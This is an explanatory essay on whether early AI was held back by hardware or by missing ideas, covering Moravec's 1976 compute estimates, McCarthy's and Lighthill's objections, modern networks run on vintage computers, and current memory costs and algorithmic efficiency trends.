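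Memory has again become one of the largest costs of a computer system, as it was in the days of the IBM 704. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that DRAM and flash memory will take 47 per cent of the large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68 per cent in 2027. The 2027 figure deserves some caution because TrendForce also expects total spending to grow by 50 per cent that year. For every $100 spent in 2026, spending on everything except memory would then have to fall from $53 to $48 during a construction boom.

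The latest figures show memory prices still rising, but more slowly. Yicai's *机构：北美CSP追加订单驱动，第三季度DRAM产业营收季增24.5%* (2026) reported on 1 December that TrendForce expects contract prices for ordinary DRAM to rise by 10 to 15 per cent in the fourth quarter of 2026. The increase is slowing partly because long-term agreements cap the price of nearly half the memory that customers buy, and partly because phone and PC makers can hardly afford more.

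Forecasts of DRAM supply differ. *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) cites industry sources who expected the leading manufacturers to supply 30 to 50 per cent less over the next two or three quarters. TrendForce expected the manufacturers to ship more bits in the fourth quarter as they expanded their factories. Both forecasts could be right if the cuts fall on customers without long-term agreements.

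TrendForce forecasts smaller price increases each quarter in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). These compound to a rise of between 8 and 31 per cent over the year. Counterpoint expects prices to level off around the middle of the year. Howell says the factories now under construction could eventually produce more memory than buyers need, which brought prices down sharply in earlier cycles.

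### The price of a trillion parameters

A model with 10¹² parameters at one byte each needs 8 × 10¹² bits of memory. At 20 cents a bit, that much core memory would have cost $1.6 trillion, about three times the gross domestic product of the United States in 1960. At IBM's price of 88 cents a bit, it would have cost $7 trillion.

The same 8 × 10¹² bits come to 931 gigabytes. That much memory in DDR5 kits would cost between $19,000 and $20,400 at September 2026 retail prices, compared with about $3,500 a year earlier. Serving the model to users at a useful speed would require high-bandwidth memory (HBM). TrendForce forecasts that HBM4 will cost $3 to $5.50 a gigabit in 2027, so the memory for one copy of the parameters would cost between $22,000 and $41,000.

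## Were the machines too small, or were the ideas missing?

No AI laboratory of the 1970s could have bought the memory that a large language model needs, and researchers disagreed about how much more hardware would have helped them. Most of the field's founders thought that they did not yet know how to program intelligence, and that existing computers were large enough for them to make progress. But in 1976 Hans Moravec, a graduate student at Stanford, calculated that the computers were about a million times too slow.

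### The case that programs were the obstacle

Before the field had its first results, its founders already saw programming as a bigger obstacle than hardware. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) admitted that existing computers might be too slow and have too little memory to simulate many of the brain's higher functions. But they wrote that "the major obstacle is not lack of machine capacity". It was that nobody could write programs that took full advantage of the machines they had. Their co-author Nathaniel Rochester of IBM had helped design the IBM 701, so the group knew how small those machines were.

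The 1955 "Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence" argued that if a machine can do a job, a programmer can make a computer simulate that machine. This follows from Turing's work on the universal machine, but his proof allows the computer unlimited time and tape, so it can't show that a few thousand words of memory are enough. Researchers in 1955 also had almost no experience to judge by, since the Logic Theorist was not yet running.

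Turing's 1950 claim that the problem was "mainly one of programming" was weaker than the Dartmouth group's claim, because he was counting on future machines with up to 6,000 times the memory of the Manchester computer, while the Dartmouth group was talking about the computers of 1955.

In the 1970s, McCarthy still thought that research had not reached the point where faster computing alone would allow large advances, and that nobody could predict when human-level AI would arrive because it would need conceptual breakthroughs. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls him joking that AI needed "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins". The missing idea McCarthy mentioned most often was a general way to represent knowledge of the world in a program. In *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, he wrote that most researchers expected to need one before machines could acquire much knowledge for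 themselves.

Chess gave his view some support, at least on memory. A typical program of the mid-1970s that played moderately well took about 16,000 words for its instructions and data, a sixteenth of what a PDP-10 could address. A programmer could fill the rest with a table of positions already evaluated, as Greenblatt had probably done. Chess masters still beat the programs easily.

### How much computing does seeing take?

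Moravec came to the opposite conclusion while programming a vehicle to find its way around obstacles with a television camera. The PDP-10 was far too slow to do this in real time. In *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence*, Moravec (1976) tried to estimate how much faster a computer would need to be.

He began with the retina because physiologists had worked out what many of its nerve cells do. These cells perform simple operations on small patches of the image, such as detecting edges or movement. He assumed that the rest of the visual system computes about as intensively as the retina, in successive layers that produce increasingly abstract descriptions of the scene.

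The human optic nerve has about a million fibres, so he treated each image as a million pixels, or dots. The part of the brain that handles vision is about a thousand times as thick as the layer of cells that applies one simple operation, so he allowed a thousand operations per image. The eye can process about ten images a second. Multiplying these together gives the work of the whole system:

10⁶ pixels × 1,000 operations × 10 images a second = 10¹⁰ pixel operations a second

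For comparison, Moravec considered the simple operation of subtracting the average brightness of the surrounding area from each pixel. On a PDP-10, this took at least ten seconds for a picture of 256 by 256 pixels, even in carefully hand-written machine code. A million-pixel picture is about sixteen times as large, so it would take about 160 seconds. The visual system performs 10,000 operations on million-pixel images every second, so the PDP-10 was too slow by a factor of 10,000 × 160, or 1.6 million.

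He noted that the 160 seconds applied only if the picture fit in memory. At four pixels to a word, a picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels would have filled all 262,144 words that a PDP-10 could address, leaving no room for the program.

Moravec then reduced the gap by a factor of ten, because a computer is more versatile than the optic nerve and a good program might not need to apply every operation to every part of every picture. Human vision would then need what he called "a mere 100,000 PDP-10 equivalents". Interpreted Lisp would need 10 to 100 times as many machines, while taking the PDP-10s apart and rewiring their components for the job would need far fewer.

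The weakest number in Moravec's calculation is the thousand operations. Physiologists understood only the first few layers of the visual system, and he extrapolated their findings to the remaining layers by measuring thickness. Nobody could have listed the thousand operations, so there was no way to check whether a computer would need all of them.

### An estimate from the number of nerve cells

Moravec's second estimate did not depend on vision. He wanted a measure of computing that would apply to any device, and he started from the idea that a rock does little computing because its behaviour is so predictable. If a device can go to any of N equally likely next states, and the change takes t seconds, he defined its power as:

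compute power = log₂ N / t bits a second

He assumed that the human nervous system has 40 billion nerve cells, and that each is either firing or not and can change about once a millisecond. The number of possible next states, N, is then 2 to the power of 40 billion, so log₂ N is 40 billion. Dividing that by a thousandth of a second gives 4 × 10¹³ bits a second.

In about a microsecond, a PDP-10 could carry out one of 2⁵ instructions, using one of 2⁴ registers and one of 2¹⁸ memory locations. That makes 2²⁷ possibilities, or 27 bits per instruction and 27 million bits a second. But the order of instructions often makes no difference to the result, and correcting for this lowered the figure to 8.5 million. By the first figure, the brain is 1.5 million times as powerful as the PDP-10, and by the second nearly five million times, though Moravec gave the ratio as about a million.

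The agreement between the two estimates is less impressive than it seems. The second assumes that every nerve cell can change independently of the others a thousand times a second, so it gives an upper limit for the brain, not a measurement. The formula also gives a higher score for any kind of unpredictability, so a device that produced random noise would score highly without computing anything useful.

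Moravec used the same approach to compare memories. The PDP-10's memory held 9.4 million bits, and by his assumptions the state of the brain's nerve cells at any moment takes 40 billion bits to describe. On these figures the computer's memory was about 4,000 times too small, while the computer was a million times too slow. Turing, by contrast, had believed in 1951 that memory was the greater shortage.

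Moravec kept revising his estimate of the brain's computing power. In the 1970s he put it at about a trillion operations a second. *Power and Presence* (Moravec, 1998) gives 100 million MIPS (millions of instructions per second), a hundred times as much. He based the later figure on a more careful study of the retina, but he still had to extrapolate from the retina to the whole brain.

### A million machines for a million dollars

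Moravec thought engineers could close the gap in about ten years. He had plotted the price of a transistor, which was $100 in 1951, $10 in 1957, $1 in 1960 and 8 cents in 1965. By 1965, manufacturers were putting several on one chip. A transistor in a 1976 pocket calculator cost about a twentieth of a cent. Allowing for gains in speed and reliability, he found that the price had fallen tenfold every five years.

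He expected the cost of computing to fall faster than usual for a while. Prices had dropped especially sharply when transistor radios and calculators created mass markets, and processors were about to go into washing machines, stoves and cars. So he forecast a hundredfold fall over the next five years and the usual tenfold fall over the five after that, a thousandfold in total.

In 1976 a small processor called the LSI-11 cost under $500 in large quantities, and 32,768 more words of memory cost another $500. Together they made a $1,000 machine somewhat less powerful than a PDP-10. Moravec thought a million of these machines would roughly equal a human nervous system. They would have cost a billion dollars, or a million dollars after a thousandfold fall in price.

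Memory prices did not fall quite that fast. The price of a bit of DRAM fell about 260-fold between 1976 and 1986, based on the yearly changes Flamm measured. Memory made up roughly half the cost of Moravec's $1,000 machine, so memory prices alone would have put the machine behind schedule. He later moved the date several times.

A million computers are of little use unless they can work together, and a large part of the essay deals with connecting them. Moravec adapted a sorting network designed by K. E. Batcher. Each processor sends a message labelled with the number of the destination processor. The messages pass through layers of simple elements, each of which compares two messages and puts them in order, until all are sorted by destination. If several messages are addressed to the same processor, it receives the most urgent one and the other senders receive a notice of failure. Sorting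 N messages takes about N × log₂ N × (log₂ N + 1) / 4 elements, or roughly a hundred per processor for a million processors. Moravec's scheme needed two sorts and some extra circuitry, and he expected the network to cost no more than the processors.

He compared AI to the early days of flight. Flying with a weak engine is extremely difficult, but with enough power "a shingle will fly", and designers can refine the wings once something is in the air. With faster computers, researchers could try competing schemes and see which worked, instead of spending years looking for efficient methods that might not exist.

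### McCarthy's answer

McCarthy, who was Moravec's adviser, replied within three weeks. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*, McCarthy (1976) doubted the conclusions. He saw no guarantee that current ideas would produce human-level intelligence or vision even on computers a billion times as powerful, which was a thousand times the power Moravec was asking for. He also thought that existing computers could reach human-level intelligence, and perhaps human-level vision, if programmed well enough.

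McCarthy then conceded that the shortest path to AI "may well include the million-fold increase in processing power". This is compatible with the rest of his argument, because even if a clever enough program might run on a PDP-10, people might find a cruder program for a much faster machine sooner. McCarthy gave no calculation to show that a PDP-10 would be enough, so Moravec's position on that point was better supported, though his numbers were rough.

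McCarthy's best objection used Moravec's own figures. Moravec had written that researchers already knew brute-force solutions to most AI problems and lacked only the computing power to run them. McCarthy called this "simply false". If the claim were true of vision, a PDP-10 could apply all thousand operations in Moravec's estimate to one picture in 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours, and the newer KL-10 model could do it in about nine hours. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. So anyone who knew how to make a computer see could have demonstrated it slowly on a single photograph, but nobody had.

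A slow machine can still keep people from finding the right program, as Moravec described in the 1978 version of his essay. His vehicle took a picture every two feet and needed several minutes of computing for each. To tell whether a change to the program had helped, he often had to spend hours processing tens of pictures. Many of his more promising ideas would have made the program 10 or 100 times slower, so he could not reasonably try them. At 44 hours a picture, testing one change on ten pictures would have taken more than eighteen days.

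McCarthy was right that the program did not exist, and Moravec had a good explanation of why it was so hard to discover. They disagreed about how people find such programs. McCarthy hoped to do it mainly by understanding the problem, while Moravec wanted to do it by experiment, which needs fast machines much more than theory does.

McCarthy also criticised Moravec's use of evolution. Moravec had argued that because octopuses, birds and mammals developed clever behaviour separately, intelligence is probably not very hard to build once a nervous system is big enough. One of his examples was an octopus filmed learning to pull the cork out of a fishbowl to get at a lobster. McCarthy did not address this argument directly, but objected to a narrower one, that networks of nerve cells must have overwhelming advantages because nearly all animals have them. He replied that evolution can't reach every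 design an engineer could, though he said he might have misunderstood the point. Moravec's own list of animals raises a problem for the broader argument. He estimated that elephants' brains are about six times the size of a human's, and sperm whales' are larger still. Moravec suggested that humans were probably not the most intelligent animals individually. McCarthy thought they probably were, and if so, brain size is a poor guide to what a brain can do.

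### Thirty years at one MIPS

Moravec later argued that AI researchers had gained almost nothing from three decades of cheaper computing. He said the machines in their laboratories stayed at about 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990 because spending on each machine fell as quickly as the price of computing.

| Period | Typical price of an AI researcher's computer | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| mid-1960s | $10 million | about 1 MIPS |
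| 1970s | $1 million | about 1 MIPS |
| early 1980s | $100,000 | about 1 MIPS |
| late 1980s | $10,000 | about 1 MIPS |
| 1993 | a few thousand dollars | 10 MIPS |
| 1997 | a few thousand dollars | over 100 MIPS |

He attributed the high budgets of the 1960s to defence spending after the launch of Sputnik, and the decline to cuts after the Vietnam War. As computers became cheaper, laboratories bought more of them instead of faster ones.

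Other sources support part of this account. British researchers writing about AI in 1972 treated the PDP-10 as the standard American machine, and it remained so for years. The prices are less reliable. $10 million looks high for a typical AI machine of the mid-1960s, since Moravec himself put a new PDP-10 at about half a million dollars in the late 1960s, and IBM's large 704 systems had started at about $2 million.

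The speeds are also only approximate. The KL-10 that McCarthy mentioned in 1976 was five times as fast as the older model. Researchers in 1976 shared the computer, and Moravec estimated that this left each user about a tenth of its power. Someone with a 1 MIPS workstation to themselves in the late 1980s therefore had about ten times as much computing power as a PDP-10 user. Over the same period the price of computing fell several hundredfold or more, so Moravec's main point still holds.

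Faster computers existed all along. In 1978 the largest scientific machines cost about $10 million, ran about 100 times as fast as the original PDP-10, and offered roughly five times as much computing per dollar. AI laboratories stayed with the PDP-10 partly because Digital Equipment Corporation had designed it with time-sharing and unusual programming languages in mind, and partly because programs written in one laboratory would run in another. Donald Michie, who had founded the main British group at Edinburgh, wrote that access to the growing stock of American AI software was the overriding reason to buy a PDP-10.

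Chess was the main exception, because manufacturers lent their best machines to it for publicity. In 1977 a Northwestern University program won the Minnesota Open against strong human players, running on a Control Data computer about 20 times as fast as those previously used for chess. In 1973 McCarthy had expected master-level play to require programs that could recognise general patterns on the board. By 1997 a computer had beaten the world champion, and Moravec credits a handful of good ideas and "especially a ten-million-fold increase" in the number of lines of play it could examine. Moravec's view was therefore closer to the truth for chess.

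He also noted that when ordinary machines finally became faster in the 1990s, computers began to read printed text and recognise speech, and robots drove themselves across the country. The timing fits his argument but doesn't prove it, because researchers had also changed their methods. Many had stopped writing rules by hand and were using programs that learned from recorded examples.

### Did researchers keep quiet about hardware?

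Moravec tried to explain why so few colleagues agreed with him. He wrote in 1976, and again in 1978, that early AI researchers had openly worried that their machines were too small. He said the field's researchers later swept the worry "under the rug", partly out of wishful thinking and partly because voicing it might make AI look impractical and cost it funding. In 2004 he recalled that people had seen his estimate of a trillion operations a second as "horribly pessimistic".

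The Dartmouth proposal supports the first part, since it raises the possibility that computers were too small before dismissing it. The second part has some indirect support. In a survey of AI for the British government's Science Research Council, the Cambridge mathematician James Lighthill wrote that scientists with military funding, as in the United States, commonly avoided disagreeing in public in the hope of getting more money for everyone. But he was an outsider who had spent two months on the subject, and he wasn't writing about hardware. The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) prints his survey with replies from four British scientists.

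Researchers did publicly ask for better computers. Two of the replies, by Michie and the psychologist Stuart Sutherland, call for Britain to buy PDP-10s. Asking for a PDP-10 was safer than saying that even a PDP-10 was a million times too slow, so these requests don't refute Moravec. Still, nobody else is on record as keeping quiet for fear of losing money, and McCarthy at least seems to have said what he believed.

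McCarthy's comments also don't fit well with "horribly pessimistic", since he wrote that he agreed with the essay's "general optimism". Perhaps both descriptions are fair, because the essay was bleak about the computers people had and very hopeful about the ones they would have in ten years.

### Lighthill and the combinatorial explosion

Lighthill thought that faster computers would not solve AI's problems. He singled out the combinatorial explosion as a general cause of the field's disappointments, and wrote that in theorem proving it had been "rapidly cancelling out any advantages from increase in computer power".

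Chess shows how this happens. Suppose a player has 30 legal moves in each position. A program that looks d moves ahead, counting each side's moves separately, has to examine about 30ᵈ final positions. If the computer becomes S times as fast, the number of extra moves it can look ahead in the same time is:

extra moves = ln S / ln 30

Moravec's millionfold increase in speed would let a machine look ahead only about four more moves (13.8 / 3.4), two by each player.

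Lighthill thought the same thing would happen to programs that dealt with knowledge, because the number of ways to combine facts grows explosively as a program has more of them. His main example was a program Terry Winograd had written at MIT, which answered questions and obeyed commands in English about coloured blocks on an imaginary table. Even with a large computer and very sophisticated programming, it could only just manage a slow conversation about the blocks. Lighthill predicted that the explosion would "violently" oppose any attempt to extend the method to a much wider subject.

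He did think hardware mattered. He listed limited computer power among the reasons researchers kept their robots to table tops and chessboards, and he was discouraged by how much computer time a program needed to tell apart everyday objects of very different shapes. This agrees with what Moravec wrote about vision a few years later.

Lighthill's argument also mostly doesn't apply to Moravec's estimate for vision. The work of applying a thousand operations to a picture grows in proportion to the number of pixels, rather than multiplying at every step like the lines of play in chess. A computer a million times as fast can process a million times as many pictures. Much of the dispute about hardware therefore depends on the task, since speed helps enormously with seeing and hearing but very little with an exhaustive search for a proof.

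Lighthill's survey led the British academic establishment to lose confidence in AI for almost a decade. He also reported that people who had studied AI research generally concluded that nobody would build a general system able to learn and handle a large body of knowledge in the twentieth century. The prediction was correct, though the combinatorial explosion may not have been the reason.

### Searching less

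AI researchers usually replied to Lighthill that they had known about the combinatorial explosion for years. McCarthy said that they had recognised it from the beginning, and earlier documents support him. The Dartmouth proposal describes solving a problem by trying all possible answers in order, and calls this inefficient. Samuel estimated the size of a complete search in checkers in 1959. Sutherland added that AI would be a dull subject if computers could become intelligent just by running enormous searches.

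Researchers met the combinatorial explosion with heuristics, rules that tell a program which possibilities to ignore. Lighthill knew about these but objected that people had to supply them, so the intelligence was the programmer's. Sutherland answered that learning how to express such knowledge in a program was the whole point of the research, though he admitted that nobody knew how to make programs invent their own heuristics. Lighthill also doubted that heuristics would ever cope with a large body of knowledge. Sutherland called this doubt "almost an act of faith", since nobody could yet know.

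Alpha-beta, a method used in chess programs, shows how much computation a good idea can save. Suppose the program has found that after one of its possible moves, the most the opponent can win is a pawn. It then considers a second move, and the first reply it examines wins the opponent a rook. The second move is already worse, so the program can skip the other 29 replies to it. Skipping them never changes the program's choice of move. If the program happens to look at the best moves first, a search d moves deep examines only about 2 × 30^(d/2) final positions instead of 30ᵈ.

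For a search eight moves deep, that is 1.6 million positions instead of 656 billion, or 400,000 times fewer. In the best case, this idea helps nearly as much as Moravec's millionfold faster computer, and it helps more the deeper the search goes. It also makes fast hardware more useful. Because alpha-beta halves the exponent, a millionfold speed-up adds about eight moves to the search depth instead of four. Real programs save less because they don't always look at the best move first.

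Programs can also consider fewer moves. If a program looks at only the five most promising moves in each position, a millionfold speed-up lets it search between eight and nine moves deeper, even without alpha-beta, but it may overlook the right move. McCarthy reported that chess programs' mistakes usually came from failing to examine an important line of play, and only rarely from misjudging a final position.

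A program can also develop its own heuristics, which Sutherland had named as one of the problems AI still had to solve. Computers mastered the board game Go by learning which moves were worth considering. A typical Go position has about 250 legal moves, so a millionfold speed-up lets plain search look only about two and a half moves further ahead. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the leading professional Lee Sedol in 2016, used neural networks that had learned from human games and from games against itself. One network selected a small number of promising moves, and another evaluated the resulting positions. McCarthy had written in 1973 that a successful Go program would certainly need to be able to divide a problem into parts and combine the results. DeepMind did not program this ability into AlphaGo, though its networks may have learned something similar. Training them took far more computing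 than any laboratory of the 1970s could have provided.

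## Could the old machines have run today's methods?

McCarthy believed the computers of the 1970s could reach human-level intelligence if somebody programmed them well enough. Programmers can now test part of this claim, because they know methods nobody had then and some of the old machines still work. They have run small versions of modern neural networks on computers from the 1970s, 1980s and 1990s. A modern chess program could have played at world-champion strength on a desktop computer of 1994. A PDP-10 could have run a very small language model, but it would have needed years to train one that filled its memory.

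### A language model for the PDP-10

Training a model takes far more computing than running it afterwards. To run a model, the computer multiplies each parameter by an input and adds the result to a total, which takes about two operations per parameter for each token. In training, the computer also uses backpropagation, which works backwards from the error through the same calculations to find how to change each parameter to improve the prediction. This takes about four more operations per parameter, so training takes about six per parameter for every token of the training text.

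The PDP-10's maximum memory of 9.4 million bits could hold about 1.2 million parameters of eight bits each, if the program took up no space. At a million operations a second, the machine would have produced a token every 2.4 seconds.

A common rule of thumb for training is 20 tokens of text per parameter, or 24 million tokens for this model:

6 operations × 1.2 million parameters × 24 million tokens = 1.7 × 10¹⁴ operations

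At a million a second, this would have taken five and a half years. The text itself would have been affordable. If each token were a six-character word, the text would have filled 27 reels of IBM 704 tape, and keypunching it would have cost up to $120,000 at Bar-Hillel's price.

The estimate of five and a half years is too low, because the PDP-10 ran a million simple instructions a second and multiplication takes longer. Training a model also takes more memory than running it, because each step changes the parameters by amounts too small to record in eight bits. A recent training program for a smaller computer uses 64 bits per parameter. At that rate, a PDP-10 would have had room for only about 147,000 parameters. A model of that size also needs less text, so the machine could have trained it in a month. If everything had to stay in main memory, memory would have limited the model more than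 time.

One of the largest scientific computers of 1978, about 100 times as fast as the original PDP-10, could have done the 1.7 × 10¹⁴ operations in 20 days.

### Neural networks on real old machines

The program that uses 64 bits per parameter runs on a PDP-11, a smaller computer that Digital Equipment Corporation sold in the 1970s. *ATTN/11*, by the program's developer, dbrll, describes training a transformer on that computer. The transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, is the network design behind current language models. Its main component, attention, lets the network learn which other tokens to draw on when it processes each token.

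The network has 1,216 parameters and learned to reverse a row of eight digits. To do this, it had to learn to move each digit according to its position, regardless of its value. The first version, in FORTRAN, would have taken about six and a half hours to train on the real machine. Choosing a separate step size by hand for each part of the network cut the estimate to two and a half hours. dbrll then rewrote the program in assembly language, with whole-number arithmetic and tables of precalculated values, which cut training to five and a half minutes. On a PDP-11/44 from 1979, training took about three and a half minutes, according to daily.dev's *Training a neural network on a vintage PDP-11 from 1979*.

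The program fits into 32 kilobytes of memory. For each parameter, it stores a precise value, a rougher copy for making predictions, and the latest correction. Most developers today would use Adam, a method that adjusts the step sizes automatically, but it needs two more numbers for every parameter. dbrll left Adam out because the program would then have needed 64 kilobytes.

The experiment also shows roughly how slow the arithmetic was. Each training step appears to use one row of eight digits, which takes about 58,000 operations by the six-operation rule. The PDP-11 therefore performed about 62,000 operations a second. At that speed, training the 1.2-million-parameter model would take nearly 90 years, though a PDP-10 was faster than a PDP-11.

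Hackaday's *Training A Transformer With 1970s-era Technology* (2026) takes the project as evidence that not every task needs a gigawatt data centre. But a few lines of ordinary PDP-11 code could have reversed eight digits without any learning. The developer also had help that nobody had in the 1970s, including the transformer design, AI assistants, and a modern computer for testing the arithmetic before writing the final program. A researcher in 1975 would have had to work out the design and the arithmetic by trial and error on the PDP-11 itself, starting from a version that took most of a working day to train.

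Other hobbyists have used old computers only to run models. In *Transformer AI Model Successfully Runs on Commodore 64 with 25,000 Parameters*, adunk reports that the Commodore 64, a home computer of 1982, can run a transformer of that size. It takes about a minute per token. By the two-operation rule, that is fewer than a thousand operations a second, although the processor runs at a million cycles a second. The rate is low partly because the processor has no multiply instruction.

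*TinyStories 260K for a 1998 iMac G3* provides software that runs a 260,000-parameter model on an iMac with 32 megabytes of memory. The model continues simple children's stories. At eight bits each, the model's parameters would fill less than a quarter of a PDP-10's maximum memory, and by the same rule a PDP-10 could have produced a token about every half second. But large language models wrote the stories used to train it, so nobody in the 1970s could have obtained the training text in the same way.

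Better training could not have given a PDP-10 broad knowledge, because its main memory could hold only about a hundredth of what Landauer estimated a person retains in a lifetime, and tape was too slow for looking things up.

### World-champion chess on a desktop computer

Chess needs much less stored knowledge, so it is a better test of McCarthy's claim. In *Measuring hardware overhang*, Hippke (2020) asked how well a modern chess program would play on old hardware. A "hardware overhang" exists when computers are already fast enough for a task but the available programs are too inefficient to do it.

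Hippke used Stockfish 8, one of the strongest chess programs that did not use a neural network. He limited how many positions it could search, rather than running it on old computers, and had it play 10,000 games against slower versions of itself and a series of older programs. He then used published speed tests to estimate which processor could have searched that many positions in tournament time.

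The program matched the 2850 rating of Garry Kasparov, then world champion, at 68 MIPS. A 486 processor introduced in 1994 ran at about 70 MIPS. Three years later, IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov with 30 processors and 480 special-purpose chess chips. Hippke concluded that better methods were equivalent to having 100 to 1,000 times as much computing, or about ten years of hardware progress.

This supports McCarthy's view that programmers were wasting much of what their machines could do. It doesn't show that a PDP-10 would have been enough, because 68 MIPS is about 70 times its speed. The modern program's advantage also shrank on slower machines, which Hippke explains by saying that a very slow computer can't do much with any program.

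He gave the program the same amount of memory at every speed, which may have been more than a typical old machine had. This probably made little difference. Hippke (2021) later noted in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* that the size of Stockfish's table of stored positions changes its rating by only a few points. Memory matters more for chess programs that use neural networks, since an old computer may be unable to hold the network. One such program, Leela Chess Zero, needed about twice as much computing as Stockfish to reach the same strength on a 1990s processor.

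The later article reports the opposite test, an old program on new hardware. Hippke first tried Rebel 6, a program from the 1990s, but it lost all 1,000 games against a current version of Stockfish, so he couldn't measure how far behind it was. He then compared Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021. The older version needed 32 times as much computing to play equally well. Over the same eight years, good processors priced under $1,000 became eight times as fast at running Stockfish.

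Better methods were worth a factor of 32, or five doublings, and more computing a factor of eight, or three doublings, so by this measure methods contributed about 63 per cent of the progress. Hippke instead calculated the shares from ratings, by checking how much of the rating gap the old version closed with eight times the computing. He attributed 50 to 70 per cent of the progress to better methods. The range is wide because the size of the gap differs between two rating lists. His games lasted 30 seconds or less, so the shares may be different in tournament play.

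### A digit reader from 1989

In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs trained a neural network to read handwritten digits from postal codes. Karpathy writes in *Deep Neural Nets* that this was, to his knowledge, the earliest real-world use of a network trained end to end with backpropagation. The network had about 1,000 artificial neurons and learned from 7,291 images of 16 by 16 pixels.

Karpathy rebuilt the network in 2022, and it trained about 3,000 times as fast as the original, according to *深度神经网络*, a Chinese summary of his article. He then kept the task the same and added methods developed since 1989. He used the Adam algorithm to choose the step sizes, added slightly altered copies of the images to the training data, and switched off neurons at random during training so that the network would not depend too heavily on any of them. Together, his changes removed 60 per cent of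 the errors on images the network had not seen.

These methods are simple enough to run on a computer of 1989, so a lack of ideas limited results even on a small problem. But better training could not have taught 1,000 neurons to recognise photographs or write text. By 2022 the largest models and their training sets had grown about 100-million-fold, which required better hardware.

### Why neural networks took until 2012

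David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made backpropagation widely known in 1986. Before that, one objection to neural networks was the lack of computing power. According to *History of deep learning (and some videos)*, a university timeline, Minsky and Seymour Papert held that computers could not handle the work large networks required.

Neural networks won over most computer vision researchers only in 2012. That year Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton, at the University of Toronto, entered a contest to classify photographs into a thousand categories. Allowed five guesses per photograph, their network missed the right category 15.3 per cent of the time, against 26.2 per cent for the runner-up. It had 60 million parameters and was a much larger relative of LeCun's digit reader.

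The Toronto group trained its neural network for five to six days on 1.2 million photographs, using two graphics cards. Manufacturers designed these cards for video games, but the cards can do many multiplications at once, which neural networks require. Each card had only three gigabytes of memory, so the group split the network between them. At 32 bits each, the network's parameters alone would have filled the maximum memory of 200 PDP-10s.

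Schmidhuber's *Annotated history of modern AI and deep neural networks* (2022) has a section called "It's the Hardware, Stupid!" In *Deep Learning Hardware* (2019), LeCun makes the milder claim that the available hardware and software tools greatly influenced progress.

Hardware doesn't explain the whole delay. Training data was also expensive before researchers could collect millions of photographs from the internet, and for years few people were looking for better methods. LeCun recalls in Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *The Oral History of AI* that other researchers ignored and even mocked neural networks, and he stopped working on them between 1996 and 2002. Many researchers believed that networks with many layers were too hard to train. From about 2006, Hinton and others showed that they could train such networks by first letting them learn from unlabelled data. This step later became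 mostly unnecessary when researchers adopted a simpler artificial neuron, whose output any computer of the 1980s could have calculated. It outputs zero if its total input is negative and otherwise passes the total on unchanged.

Researchers in the 1990s could therefore have trained better small networks than they did, but the 2012 network would have taken far too long to train. Without results on that scale, they had little to persuade their critics with.

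### The Bitter Lesson

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, drew a general conclusion from this history in his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He wrote that AI researchers had repeatedly tried to build their own knowledge into their programs. This helped at first, but progress then stalled, and the breakthrough came from general methods, mainly search and learning, that kept improving as computers became faster. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

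The history of chess programs mostly fits this pattern. Hsu (1999), in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, writes that early programs tried to imitate how people think about chess. Chess 4.5, a program of the late 1970s, was the first to show that relying on fast hardware might work better. Hsu designed Deep Blue's chips on that principle.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within days, in *A Better Lesson*. He argued that human ingenuity had moved to designing networks for particular kinds of data, for instance by building in the assumption that an object looks the same wherever it appears in a picture. LeCun's 1989 network already did this by using the same parameters at many positions, which also saved memory. Brooks added that people choose and label the training data, and that computing was no longer getting cheaper as quickly.

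Hippke found that better algorithms were worth a factor of a hundred or more in chess. This contradicts Sutton's essay if, as Hippke interprets it, the essay says that faster computers have contributed orders of magnitude and clever algorithms a factor of two or less. But Sutton was mainly comparing kinds of method, and Stockfish wins by searching millions of positions, which fits his argument. The essay is more convincing as advice about which methods to develop than as a claim that methods matter little.

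### How quickly do methods improve?

Researchers usually measure progress in methods by how much less computing a new model needs to match an older one. This requires a common scale of ability, since newer models are given harder tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) builds such a scale with a statistical method that *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* also describes. The method estimates the difficulty of each test and the ability of each model together, so two models can be compared even if they were never given the same test. Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithmic efficiency rises about sixfold a year.

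Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, got a much lower figure from a controlled experiment. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building and training a model and a public collection of training text. They trained small models on different combinations of the two, using up to 10¹⁹ operations per model, and gave each model ten fairly easy tests. Better recipes cut the computing needed for a given score by a factor of 3.7, while better text cut it by a factor of 12.

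If the two gains multiply, they come to a factor of 44 in six years, or a little under twofold a year. Sixfold gains every year would come to almost 47,000 over the same period. The estimates measure different things. Patel and Han tested only small models, public methods and the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Comparisons of finished models also include gains from the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good answers.

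Figures that Anthropic released on 4 December 2026 suggest that the second stage matters a great deal. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) gives the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how well its models predict text before any reinforcement learning. The successive models Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's index of ability, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

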